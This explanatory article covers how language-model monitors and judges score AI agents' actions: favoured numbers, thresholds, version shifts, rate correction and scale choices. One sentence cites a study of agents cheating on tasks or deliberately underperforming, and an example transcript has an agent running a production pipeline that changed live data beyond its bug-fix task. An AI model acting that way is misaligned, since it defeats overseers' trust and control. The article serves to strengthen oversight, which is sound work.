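Programs usually act on a monitor's score without anyone reading it. They compare the score with a threshold, then block an agent's action, send a transcript to a person or increase a count. A favoured number close to the threshold can therefore affect many decisions.

### From a score to a decision

Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a commercial monitor that checks coding agents' actions before they run. Fixed rules settle 55% of actions. A cheap model scores the rest for severity from 1 to 10 and passes those that reach a threshold of 6, about 6% of all actions, to a stronger model. The stronger model scores them again using the same threshold. If an action still scores at least 6, the product blocks it or asks the user, which happens to fewer than one action in 1,000.

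Other monitors work after the event. In a 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the AI company Anthropic describes monitors that read records of the model's work inside the company. A second stage discards 95% of one monitor's flags, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that the first stage's results can't show how many harmful transcripts reach a person. If the first stage flags 90% of harmful transcripts and the second keeps 80% of those, people see 72% of the harmful transcripts.

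A numeric prior can enter wherever a model writes a number:

| Use of the score | What a favoured number can do |
|---|---|
| Passing cases to a stronger model | A habit of writing 5 for unclear cases keeps them below a threshold of 6, so the stronger model never sees them |
| Blocking or alerting | If many cases score exactly 6, raising the threshold to 7 removes most of the alerts |
| Choosing cases for review | Many cases tie, and chance or list order decides which ones people read |
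| Reporting a rate | Cases on the wrong side of the threshold raise or lower the count |
| Reporting an average | The average stays near the favoured number even if the cases change |

### Severe and lenient monitors

The July 2026 study by Apollo Research compared 16 models as monitors on 2,904 transcripts of coding sessions. The researchers had a model insert one of five kinds of failure into real sessions: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, ignored instructions, unwanted deletions, and other safety or security problems. Each monitor received a rubric for one kind of failure, but no information about the inserted failure or its intended severity.

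Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give high scores, while Claude models tended to give low ones. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored the same transcripts higher than the other monitors did, but on average no higher than the reference scores.

Two transcripts show how much the monitors could disagree. In one, an agent saved a website token to a configuration file and correctly noted that such tokens are publicly visible anyway. In the other, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline, which made changes to live data that were hard to reverse.

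| Monitor | Public token (reference 2) | Production run (reference 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

GPT-5.4 Nano gave the public token an 8, so the scores for that transcript ran from 1 to 8. With a threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 would flag both transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 neither, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only the serious one. The monitors often gave the same account of events but rated their severity differently. Sonnet 4.6 identified the production run as a violation but rated its impact as trivial, while GPT-5.4 Nano described a worst-case scenario for a harmless token.

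GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 each gave both transcripts the same score, but two transcripts are too few to establish a favoured number. The study measures severity bias and error, not heaping. It reports the rank correlation with the reference scores, where Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest value (0.90), and the average error, where GPT-5.5 had the lowest (0.90 points). Neither shows how many different scores a monitor uses. If the true severities are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 1 to 9, a monitor that gives only 2, 5 or 8, whichever is nearest, has an average error of 0.67 points. A monitor that uses the whole scale and is off by one point on two thirds of the transcripts has the same average error.

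The reference scores also come from models. Apollo's researchers built a pipeline of several models that were told about the inserted failure, and refined it until they agreed with 99 of 100 labels they checked by hand. If the pipeline is still biased in one direction, monitors with the same bias will look more accurate than they are. The study provides little evidence about the top of the scale, because only 45 transcripts had a reference score of 10.

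### Repeated calls and mixed providers

An operator might hope to correct a monitor by running it several times and averaging the scores. If the errors of separate calls are independent apart from a constant bias, then

expected squared error = bias² + (noise variance ÷ number of calls)

Suppose monitor A scores 1.5 points too low on average, monitor B scores 0.5 points too high, and each has a noise variance of 1:

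| Scores averaged | Bias | Squared bias | Noise variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call to A | −1.5 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 3.25 |
| Five calls to A | −1.5 | 2.25 | 0.20 | 2.45 |
| One call to A and one to B | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Even unlimited calls to A would leave an error of 2.25. In Apollo's results, too, repeated calls barely reduced most models' average error, and a second call nearly always helped more when it went to a different model.

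A favoured number acts like a bias that varies from case to case. If a monitor gives a 7 both to transcripts that deserve a 5 and to transcripts that deserve a 9, it scores the first group two points too high and the second two points too low. Repeating the calls doesn't remove either error, and recalibration can't separate the two groups, as explained above.

Mixing models works best when their errors differ. If two equally accurate monitors have errors with correlation ρ, averaging their scores multiplies the standard deviation of the error by √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2). Apollo found correlations of up to 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but no comparably high correlations among Gemini models. At 0.78, averaging reduces the standard deviation by only 6%, compared with 29% for uncorrelated errors.

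The best combinations all mixed providers, but their advantage over the best single models was modest. Averaging scores from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave an average error of 0.85 points, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered it to 0.82. Apollo chose these combinations using the same transcripts it used to report their results, so the gains would probably be smaller on new transcripts. The savings may matter more than the gains in accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano together cost about 4 cents per transcript, compared with 42 cents for Opus 4.8, and Apollo reports that two cheap models often beat one expensive one.

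Averaging also gives an operator more thresholds to choose from. Two monitors that score from 1 to 10 can produce 19 different averages, and three can produce 28. But if the monitors all favour 7, many transcripts will still average exactly 7.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases

Because monitors lean in different directions, the same threshold can be strict for one and lax for another. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set the threshold from cases that already have a correct label. Their monitor follows an output as a model produces it and raises an alarm the first time a safety signal drops below the threshold. For severity scores, where high numbers mean danger, their simpler rule amounts to choosing the lowest threshold for which

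(false alarms in the sample + 1) ÷ (harmless cases in the sample + 1) ≤ the false-alarm rate the operator accepts

The added ones guard against a small sample that happens to contain no false alarms. Even when there are no false alarms, a 5% limit requires at least 19 harmless cases and a 0.1% limit requires at least 999. Limits that low are realistic. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested classifiers at false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, because performance at low rates determines whether a classifier is usable in production.

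The rule keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over possible samples. A stricter version keeps it within the limit with a chosen probability, but it needs more labelled cases and usually catches fewer harmful outputs. In experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, both versions controlled the false-alarm rate. The share of harmful outputs they caught depended on the signal. A classifier trained for the task caught nearly all of them in one dataset, while a general-purpose classifier caught fewer than 80% in another.

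Those classifiers produce probabilities, which can take almost any value, so a threshold can sit almost anywhere. When whole-number scores are heaped, the gaps between thresholds described earlier become gaps between false-alarm rates. Suppose an operator has labelled 999 harmless and 100 harmful transcripts, and the monitor overuses 7:

| Threshold | Harmless transcripts flagged | False-alarm rate under the rule | Harmful transcripts caught |
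|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 0.6% | 30 |
| 8 | 19 | 2.0% | 55 |
| 7 | 119 | 12.0% | 85 |
| 6 | 149 | 15.0% | 90 |

With a limit of 5%, the operator has to use a threshold of 8, which catches 55 harmful transcripts and uses less than half of that limit. Also flagging a random 30% of the transcripts scored 7 would use the rest and catch about 64 harmful transcripts in total.

Apollo used labelled cases to choose the models and thresholds for its product. On 1,965 actions, the default version flagged 92.9% of those with severity 8 to 10 and blocked none with severity 1 to 3. These headline figures leave out severities 4 to 7, the range around the threshold of 6, where a favoured number would matter most.

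The rule also assumes that the labelled cases resemble later traffic. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly check in which people label about 300 texts that a deployed judge has scored. The sample gives extra weight to new catalogue items, where a threshold based on older content could give wrong results. The judge passes if it agrees with the human raters about as well as they agree with each other.

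### Replacing the monitor model

A threshold can stop working when a company replaces its model, even if the traffic stays the same. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of several judges score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations, while Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by 0.33.

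Shifts of this size would greatly change how much a monitor flags. Suppose severity scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags the top 5%. The same threshold would flag 18% if the new model's scores were 0.73 standard deviations higher, and 2.4% if they were 0.33 standard deviations lower.

If replacing the model shifts every score by the same amount, an operator can correct for it by moving the threshold, but some replacements also change the order of the cases. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower than Gemma 3 did and strong ones higher, so no single adjustment could make their scores match.

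In the most extreme result, a case of heaping, Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which its predecessor had not done. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects instead of giving a score, its lists distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. The heaping persisted at temperatures from 0 to 1. Rewording the prompt partly reversed it, and it did not appear when the same model scored code reviews.

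If a monitor put 93% of its scores on 7, a threshold of 7 would flag at least 93% of transcripts and a threshold of 8 at most 7%. Selecting a fixed share of cases instead of using a threshold wouldn't solve the problem. When Mistral Small 3.2 replaced its predecessor, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, not far below the 70% expected if the new set were random. Some of this was ordinary noise, since about 45% changed on average between two runs of the same version.

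Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on labelled cases before using it. If more than half its scores fall on one value, or it barely separates good cases from bad, the operator should not deploy it. If it ranks the cases differently from the old judge by more than the usual noise, the operator should rescore old cases or keep the old judge. If only the overall level of the scores has shifted, recalibration is enough. Zhang and Yang set these limits after seeing some of their data, and tested them on proposals rather than agent transcripts. Most ordinary transcripts are harmless, so a good monitor may correctly give more than half of them a 1 and fail the first test. A monitor's test set therefore needs to cover a wide range of severities.

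Editing the prompt can have a similar effect to replacing the model. In Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026), removing the detailed rubric raised three monitors' average error by 0.084 points but left their ranking of the transcripts essentially unchanged. A team that checked only the ranking would not notice that its threshold might now be in the wrong place.

### Trend lines

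Many teams plot a monitor's average score or flag rate over time. A rise may mean that the agents are behaving worse or that the monitor has changed. Early in the deployment of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic monitor that answered without reasoning flagged 0.3% of internal traffic. A later version that reasoned before answering flagged 1%. Both the monitor and the deployment had changed, so the two rates alone can't show whether the model's behaviour had changed too.

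*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two explanations by having the current judge keep rescoring a fixed set of human-labelled items. The items never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, eight of nine average scores rose, by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 fixed items and one rescored for every five new ones, the method detected the change in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 fixed items and one rescored for every 20 new ones, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

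Checking more often does not make up for an unsuitable test. Li also ran a standard significance test on recent scores after every new observation. It raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed, because each repetition adds another chance of a false positive.

The fixed set shows that the judge has changed, but not exactly how much to subtract from the trend line. Zhang and Yang measured a shift between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 of 0.45 standard deviations on the labelled test set and 0.73 on the wider pool of proposals.

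Heaping can distort a trend line even if the monitor never changes. Suppose a monitor gives a score of 2 to any transcript with a true severity below 5 and 8 to the rest. If the true severity of every transcript rises from 2 to 4, the average score stays at 2, but when it then rises to 5, the average jumps to 8. A chart of how often the monitor gives each score would at least show that it uses only two scores.

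### Correcting a counted rate

If a team wants to know what share of transcripts contain a certain failure, counting labelled cases is safer than asking a model for the rate, as with the customer complaints above. The team can correct the count for the monitor's known errors, but there is no standard way to correct a model's estimate.

The correction needs two figures from labelled cases. Sensitivity is the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. Suppose these are 0.80 and 0.95, and 40 of 1,000 transcripts are harmful:

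| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 32 | 48 | 80 |

The monitor flags 8% of cases when the true rate is 4%, and most of its flags are false alarms. Such error rates are realistic. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) found that the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of cases where agents cheated on a task or deliberately underperformed, when the false-alarm rate was fixed at 5%.

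*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the relation behind the table:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for model judges:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

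Here it gives (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75 = 4%. Heaping affects this count only by putting transcripts on the wrong side of the threshold, so it doesn't matter whether the flagged transcripts all scored 8 or were spread from 7 to 10.

When failures are rare, the estimated true rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 0.93 instead of 0.95, an observed rate of 8% would imply a true rate of 1.4%, and if it were 0.97, the true rate would be 6.5%. Measuring a specificity of 0.95 to within about two percentage points takes roughly 475 labelled harmless cases.

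An observed rate below the false-alarm rate produces a negative estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, which gives a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The researchers set the estimate to zero whenever the observed rate was below that. Such a zero means the judge can't distinguish the observed rate from its own false alarms, and the true rate may be higher.

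The formula also becomes unstable when the monitor is barely better than chance, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. With a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.50, the divisor is 0.05, so a change of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the estimate by 20 percentage points.

A monitor with low sensitivity can make a common failure look rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer transactions, calculates that if such a judge flags 10% of replies as defective, the true rate could be between 29% and 56%. The range is only illustrative, because the researchers had not measured specificity and their sensitivity figure was based on types of defect instead of individual replies.

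Sensitivity and specificity depend on the monitor, its prompt, its threshold and the kind of traffic. If a new monitor's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, a true rate of 4% appears as 13.2%, compared with 8% under the old monitor. Correcting 13.2% with the old monitor's sensitivity and specificity would give 10.9%, so the team has to measure both again after replacing a monitor.

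## Does changing the scale, the prompt or the temperature help?

An operator who finds that a model overuses 95 or 8 can try changing the scale, the instructions or the temperature. These changes require no access to the model's internals, so they can be tried on most commercial models. They are easy to overrate, because the model's answers can spread over more values without matching the truth any better.

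### Confidence scales from 0–5 to 0–100

Dai and Wang repeated their confidence questions with five scales, from 0–5 to 0–100. The prompt defined the bottom as no confidence and the top as absolute certainty. They converted each answer to a fraction of the range, so 19 on the 0–20 scale counts as 0.95. The models' accuracy varied by less than one percentage point between scales, so any differences lie in the confidences.

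Their main measure is an efficiency ratio from research on metacognition, the ability to judge one's own performance. It is meant to compare how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with the best separation its skill at the task would allow. A ratio of 1 means the confidence reaches that limit.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
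| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

All seven models had their highest ratio at 0–20. On general-knowledge questions, the gains for GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick stayed the same at temperatures of 0.3 and 1. Prompting GPT-5.2 to act as a well-calibrated forecaster didn't change its gain either, nor did swapping the meanings of the two endpoints in the prompt.

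Heaping also fell on the 0–20 scale. On the same questions, multiples of 5 made up 61% of GPT-5.2's confidences, down from 94% on the 0–100 scale. They would make up 24% if the model used all 21 values equally. The entropy rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits.

The 0–20 scale offers no finer choices than the 0–100 scale, because its 21 values correspond to the multiples of 5 from 0 to 100. If the gain is real, it probably comes from avoiding the model's default numbers. A model that writes 95 out of 100 by default may not favour 19 out of 20.

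### What the efficiency ratio measures

The ratio comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions between two options, such as whether a faint signal was present or absent. Its basic measure is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Someone who reports a signal on 84% of the trials that have one, and on 16% of those that don't, has a d′ of about 2.

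Meta-d′ is the d′ that a person with perfect insight into their own accuracy would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If the ratings of the person above fit a meta-d′ of 1.4, the efficiency ratio is 1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.7. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, interpret such a ratio to mean that the person loses 30% of the available evidence when judging confidence. The ratio has critics, but *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* found no alternative that clearly outperforms it.

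Dai and Wang use the same names for a simpler calculation. They count a confidence as high if it exceeds a fixed cut, either 0.9 or 0.95, and define meta-d′ as

z(share of right answers with high confidence) − z(share of wrong answers with high confidence)

Fleming and Lau call this type 2 d′ and advise against it. It assumes that the confidences for right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, which is usually false, so the result can change when a model merely becomes more or less confident overall. It can also depend on the cut, as in this invented example:

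| Confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 31 |
| 95 | 43 | 38 |
| 90 or lower | 7 | 31 |

Lowering the cut from 0.95 to 0.9 almost doubles the result, even though the confidences are the same. With a cut of 0.95, only 100 counts as high, and the result is z(0.50) − z(0.31) = 0.50. With a cut of 0.9, it is z(0.93) − z(0.69) = 0.98.

A fixed cut also affects the scales differently. With a cut of 0.9, both 19 and 20 count as high on the 0–20 scale, but only 10 does on the 0–10 scale and only 5 on the 0–5 scale. This may partly explain the coarse scales' low ratios. Comparing 0–20 with 0–100 is fairer, because the cut falls in nearly the same place on both.

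The ratio's other half, d′, is also a problem, because Dai and Wang calculate it from the model's confidences, whereas the standard method uses people's answers to the task. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that open-ended questions provide no d′, because answering them involves no choice between two fixed options. If both halves of the ratio come from the same table of confidence and correctness, the ratio stays near 1 whatever the model's insight, and departs from 1 only because of the shapes of the distributions. Cacioli had used the ratio in an earlier version of the paper and withdrew those results. Dai and Wang get ratios well below 1, presumably because they use different cuts for the two halves.

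Their figures support this criticism. Dividing meta-d′ by the ratio recovers the d′ they used, which should be higher for more accurate models and should not depend on the confidence scale. Yet d′ is nearly the same for Qwen3 30B (1.97), which got 68% of the questions right, and GPT-5.2 (2.00), which got 81% right. When Llama 4 Scout's confidence scale changed from 0–100 to 0–20, its d′ fell from 2.00 to 1.87, although its accuracy hardly changed. Its meta-d′ rose by only 2%, so most of the 9% rise in its ratio came from the lower d′.

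The calibration results are no more reliable. GPT-5.2's calibration error on general knowledge fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with the 0–20 scale when measured using ten bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 using ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Most of the apparent gain therefore depends on where the bin edges lie.

AUROC would be a better test because it doesn't require a cutoff and isn't affected by the overall level of confidence, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0–100 scale. The 0–20 scale is worth trying, though there is little evidence so far that it makes confidences more informative.

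### Ranges that start at 60 or end at 73

Dai and Wang also raised the bottom of the scale to 20, 40 and 60 while keeping the top at 100. On a scale from 60 to 100, a model with moderate confidence should write about 80. To see how much of each range the models used, they measured the span of the middle 90% of reports:

| Range | GPT-5.2, share of range | GPT-5.2, points | Qwen3 30B, share of range | Qwen3 30B, points |
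|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 12.4% | 12.4 | 7.8% | 7.8 |
| 20–100 | 14.1% | 11.3 | 6.5% | 5.2 |
| 40–100 | 10.8% | 6.5 | 4.8% | 2.9 |
| 60–100 | 7.2% | 2.9 | 3.1% | 1.2 |

The models' reports bunched more tightly near the top, which is the opposite of what the narrower range required. Ignoring the new lower limit doesn't explain this, because the reports would then have kept the same span in points. Nor does anchoring on that limit, which would have pulled the reports down towards 60.

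The efficiency ratio also fell, from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 for Qwen3 30B. Part of this drop may come from the cutoff for a high answer. The cutoff is 0.9 of the way up the range, which is 96 on a 60–100 scale, so a habitual 95 would no longer count as high. The shrinking span doesn't depend on a cutoff, so it is stronger evidence against narrow ranges.

Irregular ranges can be used to test whether a model still favours round numbers when the endpoints aren't round. If the model used every value in one of these ranges equally often, about 20% of its answers would be multiples of 5.

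| Range | Multiples of 5, GPT-5.2 | Multiples of 5, Qwen3 30B | Out of range, GPT-5.2 | Out of range, Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 94.2% | 95.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| 0–97 | 89.1% | 92.8% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 0–73 | 76.8% | 82.6% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| 3–38 | 58.3% | 68.4% | 8.6% | 21.2% |

The last two columns count only reports that fell outside the range by more than 5% of its width, such as a 40 on the scale from 3 to 38. The odd endpoints weakened the preference for round numbers but did not remove it. They also led to reports outside the scale, and an operator can't interpret a confidence of 40 on a scale that ends at 38. GPT-5.2's reports on that scale were less often round and more varied than on 0–100, yet its meta-d′ fell from 1.84 to 1.45. Meta-d′ is unreliable for the reasons above, but nothing in the results suggests that the extra variety was useful.

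### Temperature, calibration and range for model judges

Sato and colleagues tried three remedies on the tuned judges described earlier, using the English–German translations and the English grammar corrections. They again averaged ten scores per item and used kurtosis as an imperfect measure of heaping.

The first remedy was to vary the temperature from 0.4 to 1.3. Higher temperatures reduced kurtosis, especially for the judges whose scores clustered most on favoured numbers. But agreement with people was highest at 1.0 for Gemma and at 0.7 for the other three judges, and a very high temperature could reduce that agreement.

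The formula from the first section suggests why. At temperature T, the chance of each score is proportional to

prior(y)^(1/T) × support(y)^(1/T)

A higher temperature therefore weakens the effect of the evidence as much as the effect of the prior. In the essay example, raising the temperature to 2 lowers the chance of the favoured 7 from 45% to 35%, but 7 is still the most likely score, and the judge gives implausible scores more often.

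The second remedy, distribution calibration, gives less weight to scores that the judge overuses. Each of the ten scores gets the weight

(how often people give that score) ÷ (how often the judge gives it)

Suppose people give an 8 to 30% of translations and a 6 to 20%, while the judge gives an 8 to 60% and a 6 to 10%. An 8 then has a weight of 0.5 and a 6 has a weight of 2. If the judge gives one translation nine 8s and one 6, the average falls from 7.8 to (4.5 × 8 + 2 × 6) ÷ 6.5 = 7.4. If it gives ten 8s, the average stays at 8 whatever the weights, so ties remain, as they do after recalibration. It also assumes that new items are about as good as those people have already scored. These are some of the results:

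| Judge and task | Kurtosis before | Kurtosis after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, translation | 128.17 | 47.93 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Mistral, translation | 52.92 | 3.39 | 0.198 | 0.147 |
| Llama 3, translation | 21.05 | 11.89 | 0.347 | 0.380 |
| Mistral, grammar | 8.49 | 0.11 | 0.250 | 0.297 |
| Llama 3, grammar | 3.51 | 0.99 | 0.180 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2, grammar | 2.20 | 8.16 | 0.369 | 0.353 |

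Kurtosis fell in six of the eight cases. Agreement with people rose in three of those six and fell in the other three. Llama 3's grammar scores became much less sharply peaked, but they also lost almost all of their agreement with people.

The third remedy was to change the score range in the prompt, which Sato and colleagues consider the most promising. On grammar corrections, the results were:

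| Judge | Kurtosis, 1–5 | Kurtosis, 0–9 | Kurtosis, 1–100 | Agreement, 1–5 | Agreement, 0–9 | Agreement, 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −0.58 | 1.03 | 5.38 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Mistral | 1.95 | 8.49 | 12.09 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 | 0.73 | 3.51 | 2.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2 | 2.13 | 2.20 | 4.63 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Every judge's kurtosis was lowest on the 1–5 range, but Qwen2's agreement with people was highest on 0–9. Mistral's agreement was the same on 1–5 and 1–100, although its kurtosis was six times as high on 1–100. The best range also depended on the task. On translations, changing the range from 0–9 to 1–100 raised Gemma's agreement from 0.08 to 0.14 but slightly lowered Llama 3's and Qwen2's.

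### Does any range suit every judge?

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales more directly by having people use them too. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Both groups could give fractional scores, so the 0–5 scale allowed more than six values. The researchers compared the groups' average scores using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one group scores consistently higher.

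| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Quality of chat replies | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale agreed best with people overall, but its lead over 0–100 is small, and each kind of item had only 25 examples. The best scale also differed between judges. DeepSeek V3.2 agreed better with people on 0–5 than on 0–100 (0.696 against 0.624), while Mistral 7B agreed better on 0–100 (0.643 against 0.596). Temperature again mattered little. Llama 3.3 70B's agreement on the 0–5 scale stayed between 0.741 and 0.765 at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.

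The poor result for 0–10 may be due to the human scores rather than the models. On that scale, people agreed with one another least, while the models agreed with one another most. A judge can therefore seem to improve on a new scale because the human scores are more consistent.

### Telling a forecaster to avoid round numbers

A simpler remedy is to ask the model not to round. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* tested this as one of 37 variations on a plain request for a probability, using four models and 100 questions about real events. The added sentence was "Make sure that your predictions do not unnecessarily favour round numbers."

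Accuracy did not improve. The Brier score got worse by 0.011 in the main analysis and by 0.007 in a simpler one, and neither change was statistically significant.

The test could hardly have detected an improvement. Rounding to the nearest ten percentage points adds only about 0.0008 to the score on average, as calculated earlier, and the standard error in the simpler analysis was about 0.0047, almost six times as large. The worsening, if real, is larger than the 0.0025 that a shift of up to five points can add to an accurate forecast's score, so the instruction must have affected the forecasts in some other way.

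### More digits without more information

Suppose a model states a confidence of 85 for each of 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right. When told to avoid round numbers, it picks 83, 84, 86 or 87 at random for each answer. None of the reported confidences is now a multiple of 5, and their entropy has risen from 0 to 2 bits. But about 80% of the answers at each value are right, so an answer given 87 is no more likely to be right than one given 83.

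Replacing a favoured number with random nearby values leaves AUROC the same on average, because a random order earns the same half credit as a tie. It can do harm if the ranges for different scores overlap. For example, if the model spreads its 85s over nearby values and also replaces 90 with random values from 86 to 94, some answers that deserved a 90 will rank below answers that deserved an 85.

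The new digits are informative only if accuracy rises with them, for example if 76% of the answers given a confidence of 83 are right and 84% of those given 87. An operator would need about 400 answers at each value to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A prompt can get a model to report a distinction it had been rounding away, but asking for unusual digits doesn't ensure this. Corrections that use token probabilities at least start from differences already present in the model's output.

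### Choosing a scale

The best scale depends on the model and the task, so an operator should compare a few, such as 0–5, 0–20 and 0–100, on labelled cases like those the model will see in use. The model should score every case twice on each scale, because a difference between two scales means little if two runs on the same scale differ as much.

The comparison should use the measure that matches the decision. For a monitor with a fixed review budget, this is the number of harmful transcripts among those that people will read. For a confidence threshold, it is the accuracy of the answers that pass and the share that are rejected. AUROC is useful for a general comparison. Entropy and the share of multiples of 5 can help explain a poor result, but good scores on them aren't a reason to choose a scale.

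An operator who compares scales on a small test can easily pick the wrong one. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03. The best of several scales will also look better than it is, because its score is partly luck. The operator can correct for this by choosing the scale on half of the labelled cases and testing it on the other half.

A new scale also needs a new threshold. A cut-off of 90 out of 100 corresponds to 18 out of 20 arithmetically, but the model may not give those scores to the same cases. When Li, Zhao and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to make the three scales comparable, the intraclass correlation between the scales averaged 0.96 for moral judgements but only 0.74 for chat replies.

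## Can the prior be removed from the output?

When a model gives a score of 8, its token probabilities also show how likely it was to give a 7 or a 9. An operator who can see these probabilities can use them to compute a weighted average of all the possible scores instead of taking the one the model wrote, which separates cases that would otherwise tie. The operator can also divide each score's probability by the model's prior for that score, which removes the pull towards favoured numbers.

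The judge from the first section gave scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8 with probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.25. Averaging these scores gives 6.85, which still includes the effect of the prior. To remove it, we divide each probability by the prior weight for that score (0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5), which gives 1, 2, 1.5 and 0.5. Rescaling these to sum to one recovers the original support for each score, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, with a mean of 6.3.

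Suppose the same judge grades two more essays. For the second essay, the evidence supports the four scores with weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. For the third, it supports only a 7.

| Essay | Most likely score | Mean of the reports | Mean after dividing by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 6.85 | 6.3 |
| Second | 7 | 7.19 | 6.7 |
| Third | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

With greedy decoding, all three essays get a 7. Averaging separates them, but it ranks the second essay above the third, because the prior raises a score more when the evidence is vague. Dividing by the prior ranks the third essay highest, so it can correct the ranking as well as the level, which recalibrating the written scores cannot do.

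### Averaging over the possible scores

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean score with the most likely one. They gave four judges pairs of answers with known human preferences. A method earned full credit for scoring the preferred answer higher and half credit for a tie. Across several kinds of prompt, the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The table shows accuracy on one set of 2,985 pairs, when the judges scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 9.

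| Judge | Most likely score, no reasoning | Mean, no reasoning | Most likely score, after reasoning | Mean, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 64.3% | 64.6% |

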